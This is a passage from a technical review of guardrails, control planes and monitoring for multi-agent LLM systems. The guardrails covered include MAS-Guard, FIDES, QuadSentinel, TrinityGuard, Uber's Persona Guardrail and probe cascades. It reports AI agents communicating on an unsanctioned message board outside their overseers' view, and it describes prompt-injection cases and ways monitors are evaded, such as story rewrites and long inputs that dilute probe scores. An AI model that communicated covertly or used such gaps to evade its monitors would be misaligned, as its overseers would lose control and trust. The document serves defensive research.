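Three cases illustrate the difference. In OverThink, a retrieved document tells the agent to solve an unrelated math exercise and put the result in its answer. Such an instruction is out of place in a search tool's output, and the local check blocked it. In AgentLeak, an assistant sent a reviewer an ordinary draft letter that contained a social security number and a request to remember it. The local checks let the message through, but a check that used the charter could determine that the reviewer wasn't entitled to the number. In TAMAS, someone who claimed to be a director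 of e-learning expanded a quiz for one student into a request for every student's records. The tools and formats were all permitted, so only the topic check stopped it.

Fixed checks had few chances to stop attacks because most attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. In ACIArena, the control plane allowed unlisted routes because the underlying systems created new routes as they ran. The fixed checks stopped one ACIArena attack by blocking a message with a forbidden web address. They also take few resources to run, so an owner with definite rules has good reason to use them despite their small average effect.

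### A competitor that did better on groups of agents

The recalculation also changes the comparison with FIDES, a defence that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Kachuee and colleagues report that FIDES had lower attack success than MAS-Guard on ACIArena and AgentLeak with all three models, but a higher rate overall. Across the four multi-agent benchmarks together, FIDES comes out ahead:

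| Acting model | Unguarded | MAS-Guard | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 14.0% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 20.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 38.0% | 13.6% | 4.0% |

These figures are again the published rates weighted by the number of attack cases. They don't show that FIDES gave little or no protection on TAMAS. With Muse-Glimmer-30B, attack success on that benchmark rose from 15.2% without a guardrail to 23.9% with FIDES.

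FIDES also lost utility overall. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it scored 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for the unguarded agents, and failed the utility criterion. But with that model it fell below the limit only on OverThink, where accuracy dropped from 81.3% to 49.1%. OverThink involves answering questions from retrieved documents, which is hard for a planner that can't read them. On the multi-agent benchmarks, FIDES and MAS-Guard had almost equal utility, at about 40% and 41%.

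This advantage depends on the model. With Grok-4.3, FIDES reduced success on harmless staff database tasks from 87.4% to 67.5%, while MAS-Guard did not measurably reduce it. To choose between the two designs, an owner would need to know how much the agents' work depends on reading outside text and which attacks are most likely.

### The owner has to write the right policy

MAS-Guard enforces whatever the charters contain. If the owner forgets a restriction, the semantic checks have nothing to compare the message with. If the owner makes a charter too narrow, the checks will block useful work. Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge both risks but did not test how performance changes when a charter is incomplete or wrong.

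The researchers' own charters were unusually well informed. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote them from each benchmark's documentation and a set of sample cases. The samples didn't overlap with the test cases, and the researchers fixed the charters before the test. Even so, the ACIArena charters prohibited the benchmark's main types of attack, including leaks of its invented private identity, tampering with answers and artificial refusals. An owner facing an unknown attacker wouldn't have such a list.

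The Sandwich defence gives a rough idea of how much this knowledge helps, because its reminder also mentioned several of these attack types. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the reminder reduced attack success on ACIArena from 24.0% to 14.9%, while MAS-Guard reduced it to 11.0%. The reminder helped much less with Grok-4.3, reducing attack success from 58.1% to 50.3%, compared with 26.6% for MAS-Guard. Naming the likely attacks in advance therefore probably explains some, but not all, of MAS-Guard's advantage.

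For the AgentLeak benchmark, a program filled in a new charter for every case, using the benchmark's list of fields that the agents were allowed or forbidden to share. Kachuee and colleagues describe the result as a test of whether MAS-Guard can enforce a complete privacy contract for each task. It doesn't show that a hospital or bank could write such a contract for every request.

The evaluation also measures utility only on harmless cases, so it does not show how much legitimate work is completed during an attack. In one ASB test, a user asked for a summary of recent advances in quantum computing, and an attacker added an instruction to call an identity-theft tool. MAS-Guard blocked the whole input, so the attack failed but the user received no summary. The Delimiter defence, which marks untrusted text as data, also stopped the attack but let the agent complete one of the two steps in the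 research task. Both defences receive the same score for attack success. If attacks are frequent, a system that abandons every affected task could be easy to disable.

The experiments had no simulated user to confirm actions, so MAS-Guard withheld every action that required approval. The results may underestimate its utility, since a real user would approve some legitimate actions. They may also underestimate attack success, since a real user might approve a malicious action by mistake.

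### Messages that bypass the control plane

A control plane can check only the messages that reach it. Kachuee and colleagues assume that the software connecting the agents is trustworthy and that the guardrail can observe and intercept its traffic. They exclude attacks that bypass this software.

Agents can break this assumption without an outside attacker. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. Even the investigators' data missed a small part of the communication.

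A rule that blocks every unlisted route wouldn't stop such an exchange, because the control plane would receive no message to block. The same gap can exist in an ordinary application if two agents share a folder. When one agent writes a file and another reads it, their runtimes record a tool call and a tool result, not a message between agents. MAS-Guard's local checks might detect an injected instruction in the file, but they aren't designed to decide whether the agents may share its contents. The owner could close this gap by registering the folder as a party with its own charter and routes, as Kachuee and colleagues did for tools in several benchmarks, but would first have to know that agents can communicate through it.

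The AgentLeak results are similarly incomplete. MAS-Guard reduced leaks from 23.1% to 5.0% of attack cases, but the experiment covered only four of the benchmark's seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs and tool outputs. It left out logs, saved files and shared memory. This omission could matter because El Yagoubi and colleagues had found that shared memory leaked often.

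An owner who relies on a control plane also needs sandboxing, access control and network restrictions to close other paths between the agents. Kachuee and colleagues treat these as separate security measures that their checks can complement but not replace.

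## Rules that depend on what several agents have done together

A control plane like MAS-Guard's compares each message with the charters of its sender and receiver. Some rules also depend on what other agents did earlier. Suppose a shop uses several agents to handle refunds and limits their combined refunds to 1,000 dollars a day. A 500-dollar refund breaks this rule if the agents have already paid out more than 500 dollars that day, so the guardrail needs a record of all their refunds.

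The shop might have four rules of this kind:

| Rule | Example | What the guardrail must record |
|---|---|---|
| Joint spending limit | The agents together pay at most 1,000 dollars a day | The total paid or reserved so far |
| Required order of steps | A fraud check comes before any payment | The completed steps for each refund |
| Separation of duties | The agent that proposes a refund may not approve it | The agent that took each step |
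| Stop after repeated failures | All agents pause after five failed calls to the payment service | Recent failures by any agent |

Ordinary code can apply all four rules if the record is correct. agentguard's *Multi-Agent Safety*, a guide to a small Python library, explains how to set up some of these records. If a developer gives several agents the same session identifier, the library counts their spending and calls together. By default, agents that call a tool with the same name share one rate limit. If two agents register different limits for that tool, the library applies the first and issues a warning, so the limit could depend on which agent starts first.

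The library also offers circuit breakers, which stop calls to a service after a set number of failures and allow them again after a pause. By default, each tool has its own breaker. Ten agents with separate breakers, each with a threshold of five, could make 50 failed calls before all of them stopped. If agents share a breaker, though, one agent that keeps sending faulty requests could cut off the service for all of them. The guide's example of a shared breaker creates one state object but passes only its settings to the tools, so a developer who copies it should test whether failures in one tool stop the other.

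Separation of duties requires a reliable record of who did what. If an agent can start a second agent and have it approve the refund, the rule achieves little. *Concordat* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement for human approval, in which the model can request approval but only a function supplied by the application can grant it.

### Two refunds and one limit

Suppose the agents have already paid 400 dollars today, so 600 dollars remain. Two agents then handle separate refunds of 500 dollars at the same time:

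| Step | Event | Recorded balance | Total paid today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads the balance | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | Agent B reads the balance | 600 | 400 |
| 3 | Agent A pays 500 | 600 | 900 |
| 4 | Agent B pays 500 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 5 | Agent A subtracts 500 from 600 and saves the result | 100 | 1,400 |
| 6 | Agent B does the same | 100 | 1,400 |

Each agent stays within the limit according to the balance it read, but together they exceed it by 400 dollars. The final record also wrongly shows 100 dollars remaining, so a third agent could pay out even more.

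Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the timing of events. It involves two common database errors. Agent B acts on an outdated balance (a stale read), and its saved result then overwrites Agent A's (a lost update).

Database engineers have had ways to prevent these errors for decades, but language models make the errors more likely. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simultaneous access to shared data, points out that a model may reason for seconds or minutes while a tool acts in milliseconds. Other agents therefore have much longer to change the data after one agent reads it and before that agent acts on it. According to *S-Bus* (2026), the popular agent frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI don't control which agent may write to shared data.

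The shop can prevent the race by making each agent reserve the money before paying. If $R$ is the remaining balance and $a$ is the amount of the refund, the reservation works as follows:

$$\text{if } R \geq a, \text{ set } R \leftarrow R - a \text{ and grant the request; otherwise refuse it.}$$

The comparison and subtraction happen in one step, during which no other agent can read or change $R$. Agent A reserves 500 dollars, which leaves 100. Agent B's request for 500 then fails, and B can wait or ask a person for help. The payment tool itself should require a reservation so that an agent can't skip the check.

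A monitor could instead track what each agent reads and reject any action based on old data, but it can miss some reads. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that S-Bus, which reconstructs agents' reads from network traffic, could not detect 74% of the reads in a coding workload. A check inside the payment tool doesn't depend on detecting these reads.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the race with three agents that shared a budget for calls to a language model. The budget was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a US cent, and every call cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three agents checked the budget before any recorded its spending, and they spent 69 units in each of the 30 trials. When the agents had to reserve money under a lock, none of the 30 trials exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical because Khan turned off the model's randomness, so they show how the race works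 but not how often it would happen in practice.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, drawn from public reports about 21 software projects. His full catalogue, which also includes related feature requests and design gaps, has 110 entries. Eleven of them involve the kind of parallel delegation he tested. He searched specifically for failures, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is.

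### Delay and stuck funds

The software has to reserve budget for a call before the call runs, when the exact cost may still be unknown. In Khan's test, it reserved 31 units for each call that would cost 23. Two reservations would have totaled 62 units, which exceeded the limit, so the software admitted only one of the three agents, even though two calls would have cost only 46. A second agent could have run after the software released the 8 units the first call hadn't used, but only if that agent had tried again.

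Khan's default estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost. He calculates that this would tie up 3,000 dollars a day for a company with a prepaid account and 1,000 sessions a day averaging 50 cents each. More precise token counts brought reservations close to the actual cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each reservation.

The shop knows the amount of a refund but may not know whether it went through. Suppose Agent A reserves 500 dollars and the payment service stops responding. If the shop releases the reservation and the payment did go through, another agent's refund could push the total over the limit. If the shop keeps the reservation and the payment failed, the agents can't use that 500 dollars even though it wasn't spent.

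*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a cautious way to handle the same problem for computing resources. Its software releases a reservation if it can confirm that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum amount against the limit. This approach would keep refunds within their limit, but someone would have to check with the payment service to release amounts held for refunds that never went through.

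Reserving money causes little delay if the lock lasts only for the comparison and subtraction. If an agent held the lock while its model reasoned about the refund, every other agent might wait minutes. Yang, Li and colleagues also discuss letting agents work in parallel and checking for conflicts just before they commit their changes. This avoids the wait, but an agent that loses a conflict has to repeat its reasoning, which costs money.

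The shop could avoid a shared balance by giving each agent its own allowance. When one agent hands work to another in *Concordat*, the software takes the second agent's allowance out of the first agent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version had a bug that accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 dollars could have given another agent minus 50 and ended up with 150. The developers fixed this in the next version.

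Separate allowances can also leave money unused. If the shop split its remaining 600 dollars equally, neither agent could pay a 500-dollar refund. Similarly, when Khan divided the 60 units among three agents, each received 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none could run.

### How QuadSentinel turns written policies into rules

Unlike a spending limit, which is a number, most policies are written as sentences. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) converts these sentences into logical rules and keeps one record of the relevant facts for a whole group of agents.

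The conversion happens before the agents start work. GPT-4o breaks each policy into predicates, which are statements that can be true or false, and combines them into rules. For example, "Do not publish sensitive info" becomes

$$\neg(\text{sensitive\_info} \land \text{publish\_content}),$$

which means that the two predicates must not both be true. A person can review the rules before use. The software also lists the predicates that matter for each tool, so that a call to a publishing tool always triggers a check of both.

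Four components then examine every message and tool call:

1. The state tracker selects the five predicates closest in meaning to the event and adds any others that the tool requires. GPT-4o-mini decides whether each one is true, and the remaining predicates keep their earlier values.
2. The threat watcher uses the same model to update the acting agent's risk level, from 0 (trusted) to 4 (critical). A higher level leads to stricter checks.
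3. The policy verifier applies the rules to the recorded facts. It reports each violation with the smallest set of facts that proves it.
4. The referee allows or blocks the event. GPT-4o-mini makes the first decision, and the more capable GPT-4o reviews any decision to block. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and can try to correct its action.

Because the record covers all the agents, a fact that one establishes can affect another. In the refund example, a fraud agent could make "fraud check passed" true, which would allow a payment agent to proceed. But the predicates can't store a running total, so the 1,000-dollar limit would still need a counter.

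The components can disagree. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a summary of information about dark net markets. The state tracker marks the predicates for engaging in an activity and for illegality as true, which violates a rule. But the agent's risk level is low, and the referee allows the search because looking for information about a crime is different from committing one. MAS-Guard, by contrast, always applies the strictest response. Letting the referee allow such actions avoids some wrong blocks, but it also means that a proven rule violation no longer guarantees that the system will stop the action.

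### Tests of QuadSentinel

ST-WebAgentBench contains 256 tasks in business web applications. The researchers manually evaluated a subset of them, with a single agent performing the tasks. QuadSentinel classified 93.6% of cases correctly, compared with 91.1% for ShieldAgent, an earlier guardrail for single agents. Its recall was 10.1 percentage points higher, and it wrongly blocked 3.4% of safe cases, compared with ShieldAgent's 4.4%.

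AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests, and it includes harmless versions of the same tasks. Here QuadSentinel guarded Magentic-One, a system of several agents. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the guard to find out what each contributed:

| Version | Accuracy | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.5% | 85.2% | 2.3% |
| Without the second referee | 83.0% | 100% | 34.1% |
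| Without the threat watcher | 86.4% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| With every predicate updated at each step | 88.9% | 85.2% | 7.4% |

The second referee has the largest effect. Without it, the guard caught every harmful task but blocked about a third of the harmless ones. Adding it made wrong blocks rare but let about 15% of the harmful tasks through. A bank might reasonably prefer a different balance from a company that uses agents for web research.

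A much simpler defence, putting the policies in the agent's initial prompt, came fairly close to the full QuadSentinel system on AgentHarm, with 82.4% recall and a 5.2% false-positive rate. QuadSentinel's results depend on which models it uses. With Qwen3-235B in all four roles and no second referee, it wrongly blocked 15.9% of harmless tasks.

QuadSentinel used 3.7 million tokens on AgentHarm in addition to the agents' own 3.9 million, and increased running time by 33%. ShieldAgent used 7.3 million extra tokens and increased running time by 62%.

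These tests provide little evidence about rules that span several agents. Only one of the two benchmarks used a multi-agent system, and AgentHarm's tasks start with a harmful request, which a guard might recognise without a record of what different agents did. Neither benchmark tested a joint spending limit or two agents acting at once. If a developer let QuadSentinel evaluate two payments in parallel using the same earlier facts, the refund race could occur inside the guard.

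### Correct logic applied to wrong facts

The policy verifier can produce the wrong answer even if its logic is flawless, because a language model supplies the facts. Suppose the shop's rule requires a fraud check before payment. If an agent writes "fraud check complete" in a message without running the check, the state tracker might record the check as done. The verifier would then approve the payment as compliant with the rule.

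The model can also misjudge an event. In another example from Yang, Jiang and colleagues, an agent tries to delete a temporary log file, and the state tracker marks the file as critical to the system. The referee overrules the resulting violation. A person later replaces the vague definition of "critical" with one based on the file's location, which ordinary code could check.

The referee is less likely to correct a mistake about the past. Its prompt contains the agent's recent observations, and it must not assume anything about earlier events. If a listed violation depends on earlier information, the referee must accept that the information supports the violation. An error in the record could therefore cause wrong blocks long after the event.

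Facts can also become outdated, because the state tracker updates only a few predicates at a time and assumes that the others haven't changed. In the AgentHarm test, updating all of them raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 7.4% without catching more harmful tasks. The researchers attribute this result to irrelevant facts that confuse the later steps.

Finally, the policy may lack a predicate for the danger. In one of the researchers' examples, a compromised agent creates thousands of empty files to exhaust the computer's resources. The guard allows this because no rule covers it.

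For rules about money or completed steps, the shop can avoid many of these errors by taking facts directly from the tools. The payment service can record the amount paid, and the fraud-checking program can record its own result.

### Testing and monitoring with TrinityGuard

A company may also want to find out whether its agents can cause joint failures before it puts them to work. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TrinityGuard*, offer software for this purpose, organised around 20 types of risk in three tiers:

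| Tier | Risks |
|---|---|
| Single agent (8) | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, unauthorised code execution, hallucination, memory poisoning, tool misuse |
| Communication (6) | Spread of malicious instructions, amplified misinformation, unsafe handling of another agent's output, goal drift, message tampering, identity spoofing |
| Whole system (6) | Cascading failure, sandbox escape, insufficient monitoring, group hallucination, harmful emergent behaviour, rogue agents |

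Before deployment, TrinityGuard attacks the system with both fixed test cases and new ones written by a language model. It can forge messages between agents, plant false memories, add malicious tools and impersonate a trusted agent. Another language model then judges whether the system passed each test.

After deployment, TrinityGuard assigns a monitor to each type of risk. The monitors read a shared stream of messages, tool calls and changes in the agents' state. They raise an alert if they detect a violation, but they don't yet intervene automatically. In the refund example, a monitor might detect that two agents had exceeded the limit, but it couldn't stop the second payment.

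Wang and colleagues tested 300 workflows that another program had generated, covering areas such as coding, logistics and database work. On average, the workflows passed 6.8% of the single-agent tests, 13.2% of the communication tests and 1.3% of the system-level tests, with an average of 7.1% across the three tiers. Four sample applications built with AG2 together passed only 3 of 152 system-level tests.

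The best of these four applications was a research system in which one agent reviews another's work. It passed six of eight hallucination tests, while none of the others passed more than one. It was also the only one to pass any cascading-failure tests, with two of eight.

These figures measure how the tested systems performed, not how accurately TrinityGuard detects problems. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the monitors miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and they acknowledge that the judge's reliability needs further study. An overly strict judge could produce very low pass rates even for fairly safe systems. The generated workflows may also be less secure than the ones companies use.

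### Contracts between layers of protection

Counters, guards and monitors each depend on other parts of the system. For example, a spending counter works only if every payment passes through it. In *Position*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make such dependencies explicit with assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract specifies what a layer of protection assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold, and one layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

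Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers and illustrate them with a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the organisation's policies. The operational layer checks current conditions and blocks one visit because a medical procedure is taking place in the room. The functional layer controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident enters the corridor. They argue that no single check could do all of this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

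Agent-C, which has been cited as an example of a strong check on a single layer, uses a logic solver to enforce rules about the order of an agent's actions. It enforced these rules perfectly on retail and airline benchmarks, but it doesn't check whether outside conditions have changed.

Let $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers deliver their guarantees. The system is safe only if all three do, so

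$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O \mid U} \times p_{F \mid O,U} \;\geq\; p_U + p_O + p_F - 2.$$

Here $p_{O \mid U}$ is the probability that the operational layer succeeds when the user layer has succeeded, and $p_{F \mid O,U}$ is defined the same way. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, even if the failures are related.

This part of the mathematics is sound, but another published formula is not. Bensalem and colleagues take the lower bound above, add the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and present the result as a better lower bound. The formula leaves out a correction for cases in which all three layers fail. If the layers always fail together, in 1% of runs, the system is safe 99% of the time, but the formula gives 97% + 3% = 100%. A company that relied on it could overestimate safety when its layers share a weakness.

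The effect of shared weaknesses also depends on how the layers work together. In a chain where every layer must succeed, overlapping failures cause fewer runs to fail than separate failures. If two guards back each other up, overlap makes the system less safe. Two guards that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss 0.01% if their errors were independent, but could both miss 1% if they made the same errors.

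Measuring the probabilities is the harder problem. Even under ideal conditions, a developer would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a layer fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Agents' actions aren't independent, since each step depends on earlier ones, and a new model would require new measurements. An attacker can also search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, so a rate measured in normal use may not apply during an attack. Bensalem and colleagues recognise that standard statistical methods don't fit these systems and describe their bounds as a target for certification that developers can't yet use in practice.

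Their framework also covers only one agent. To extend it to several, they suggest adding a layer that would trace each instruction back to an authorised person. The refund race suggests that shared data would need attention too, because one layer could correctly guarantee that 600 dollars remain, but another agent could spend the money before the next layer relied on that guarantee.

The shop can still use contracts without estimating probabilities. The counter could guarantee that reservations never exceed 1,000 dollars a day, on the assumption that no other program can change the balance. The payment tool could guarantee that it pays each reservation at most once and never pays without one. Engineers could then test both guarantees by sending many simultaneous requests and interrupting some payments.

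## Serving many agents from one large classifier

The counters in the refund example are ordinary code and need very little computing power, but a capable guard model usually needs a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). If each agent had its own GPU, the GPU would sit idle whenever the agent had nothing to check. A company can instead run one guard model as a service that all its agents call.

Each agent can still have its own policy if the service puts the policy in the model's input. In MAS-Guard's topic checks, for example, a general-purpose model receives the relevant charters along with each message. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. Uber also tried training a classifier on examples of what particular agents should and shouldn't do. The classifier worked well for those agents but worse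 for new ones, and it needed retraining when an agent's job changed.

### One message through the service

Suppose a shared service checks step 6 of the staff database example, in which the orchestrator asks the notification agent to email the summary:

1. The software that connects the agents holds the message and sends a copy to the service, along with the name of the receiving agent.
2. The service looks up that agent's policy and builds a prompt from three parts: instructions that are the same for every check, the agent's policy, and the message.
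3. A router picks one of several GPUs that run the same guard model, and the request joins a queue there.
4. The GPU processes the request in a batch with others that arrived at about the same time.
5. The model answers "allow" or "block", and the connecting software delivers or stops the message.

Batching saves time because a GPU can load the model's parameters from memory once for each step of the calculation and use them for several requests. A batch of eight therefore takes much less time than eight separate requests, although some requests have to wait for the batch to start. A hundred agents sharing a classifier will often send enough messages to fill a batch, which one agent seldom does.

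The short answer also saves time. A language model can read all the tokens in a prompt (words or pieces of words) in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, measured several guard models in batches of eight:

| Guard model | Average tokens written | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 3.1 | 29 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.5 | 64 ms |
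| WildGuard | 20.9 | 74 ms |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 285.2 | 792 ms |

GuardReasoner is slow because it writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. Despite this extra step, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.0 out of 100, below the 84.5 that Qwen3Guard scored under the more favourable of two ways of reading its labels.

An agent that receives only a verdict of "block" has little to help it correct its action. Liu and colleagues' 8B model decides in 57 ms without writing out its reasoning, and a second, smaller model writes an explanation only on request, which takes another 245 ms.

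### Reusing the computation for repeated text

The model has to process the whole prompt even for a one-word answer, and most of the prompt is the same each time. In Uber's service, the instructions and policy make up about 93% of the input tokens.

A language model computes a set of numbers for each token it reads and stores them for use in processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the service can compute the numbers for that text once and reuse them. This technique is called prefix caching. From the first word that differs, the model has to process everything again, even if the rest of the text is identical. The common instructions therefore need to come first and the message last.

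Different policies for different agents reduce the saving. Let $q$ be the length of an agent's policy, $u$ the length of the message, and $h$ the share of checks for which the GPU already has that policy's numbers stored. If the common instructions are always stored, the average number of tokens to process is

$$u + (1-h)\,q.$$

A hypothetical 1,000-token prompt might contain 200 tokens of common instructions, 730 of policy and 70 of message. The model would process only 70 new tokens per check if every agent had the same policy, but 800 if the right policy were never cached. If it were cached nine times out of ten, the average would be 143, about twice the minimum.

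A GPU keeps stored text in the same limited memory it needs for requests in progress. A busy agent's policy will probably stay in memory, but the policy of an agent that acts twice a day probably won't. Uber's router takes account of which GPU already holds the matching text. This raises $h$, but it can also send all of a busy agent's checks to the same GPU. Pal and colleagues don't report how often the service finds a stored policy, so their results don't show how much of the saving would remain with hundreds of different policies.

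Checks on messages between agents would make reuse harder. In MAS-Guard, each check needs the charters of both the sender and the receiver. If the sender's charter comes first in the prompt, the service can reuse the processing of that charter for any receiver, but it has to process the receiver's charter again for each new sender. A charter written for a single task, like those in the AgentLeak experiment, can be reused only in later checks for that task.

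### Uber's Persona Guardrail

Uber's policies describe what each agent is for. They list the allowed kinds of request and response, and can also list prohibited ones. A ride-booking assistant, for example, shouldn't give medical advice, even when the question is harmless.

The service checks the user's message before it reaches the agent (step 1 in the staff database example) and the final answer before it reaches the user (step 9). It wouldn't inspect the planted instruction in the database or the email to a stranger, although it might block a final answer that revealed the problem. Pal and colleagues didn't test indirect prompt injection or tool misuse, but they plan to add checks on tool calls. The agents sharing the service are separate assistants, and the tests don't include agents working together on a task.

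A user has to wait for both checks, so Uber set a target for each call to the guard model: at least 90% of calls should finish in under 100 ms. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic host couldn't meet this target consistently because of network and serving delays. Uber therefore compared open models that it could run on its own hardware:

| Model | Median time | Harmless requests approved | Attacks approved |
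|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |

The ranges for harmless requests cover three test sets. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. It blocked almost no harmless requests and was faster than most of the smaller models, but it approved more attacks than any other model in the table. Qwen3-VL-30B approved about half as many attacks but was too slow.

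Uber then built a serving system designed around this workload, including its one-token answers and long common prefix. It cut the time per call by about 30% compared with Uber's earlier general-purpose system. In a test on one GPU with 5 to 50 requests per second, the 90th percentile time per call stayed between 57 and 61 ms, while the 99th percentile rose from 77 ms at the lightest load to 104 ms at the heaviest. These times exclude the network and the agent's own software.

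The system also rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens before they reach a GPU. Only 2.1% of Uber's production prompts exceed this limit, but documents and query results that agents pass to each other could exceed it much more often.

### How much a specific policy helps

To test accuracy, Pal and colleagues built a benchmark with four imaginary assistants, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. They gave the same classifier five versions of each assistant's policy:

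| Policy in the prompt | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted uses | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Same list, revised after studying errors | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of prohibited uses only | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

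The classifier caught most open attacks even with a general description. The list of permitted uses helped mainly with reasonable requests meant for a different agent, such as asking the banking assistant to book a hotel. These misdirected requests are the part of the test most relevant to a group of specialized agents, where a compromised agent might send another an ordinary-looking request outside its role.

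Two features of the benchmark favour this method. Pal and colleagues based the correct answers on the same lists of permitted uses that they gave the classifier, so the test can't reveal errors in the lists. They also revised the lists after studying errors on the test messages. A further test on messages not used in the revision gave almost the same accuracy, 96.0%, so the revision probably didn't just fit the lists to particular examples.

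Adding a list of prohibited uses caught more attacks but more than doubled the false-block rate. In production, Uber nevertheless keeps a central list of attack patterns that applies to every agent, so its engineers need to add each new pattern only once. Pal and colleagues report that, in production, fewer than 1% of legitimate messages are blocked and fewer than 2% of forbidden ones get through, but they don't publish the underlying data.

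### Probes that read a model's internal activity

A guard service has to read every message again after the agent's own model has read it. A probe avoids the second reading. It is a small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top a + b)$$

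Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

Probes add very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

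Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic use a probe to detect attempts to get Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores the conversation as Claude writes its answer. In training, they averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

Probes are less accurate when the text differs from their training examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in these long inputs, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A design that used the highest score from any ten-token stretch missed 3%.

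The same improved probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an ordinary guard model, missed 21%. Agents often paraphrase each other's messages, so this kind of weakness could matter in a multi-agent system even if no attacker disguises anything.

### Sending only doubtful cases to the large model

Both companies pair a probe with a larger classifier in a cascade, a sequence in which a cheap check handles most cases and passes the rest to an expensive one. In Anthropic's version, the probe examines everything and escalates an exchange when its score exceeds a threshold. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

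$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The first threshold can be low because escalating an exchange doesn't mean refusing it. Anthropic ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others. They paid people to find ways past each one and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions:

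| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One large classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

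The reduction in cost is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the final system's rate is based on a single success. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rates of all the other systems. The target questions and the payments also changed between some rounds.

The combined score works partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with the small external classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues used the same data to choose each pair's weights and to compare the pairs, so this benefit may be slightly exaggerated.

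Google's cascade has two thresholds. If $s$ is the probe's score, the decision is

$$
\begin{cases}
\text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1, \\
\text{ask the larger model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2, \\
\text{flag as an attack} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2.
\end{cases}
$$

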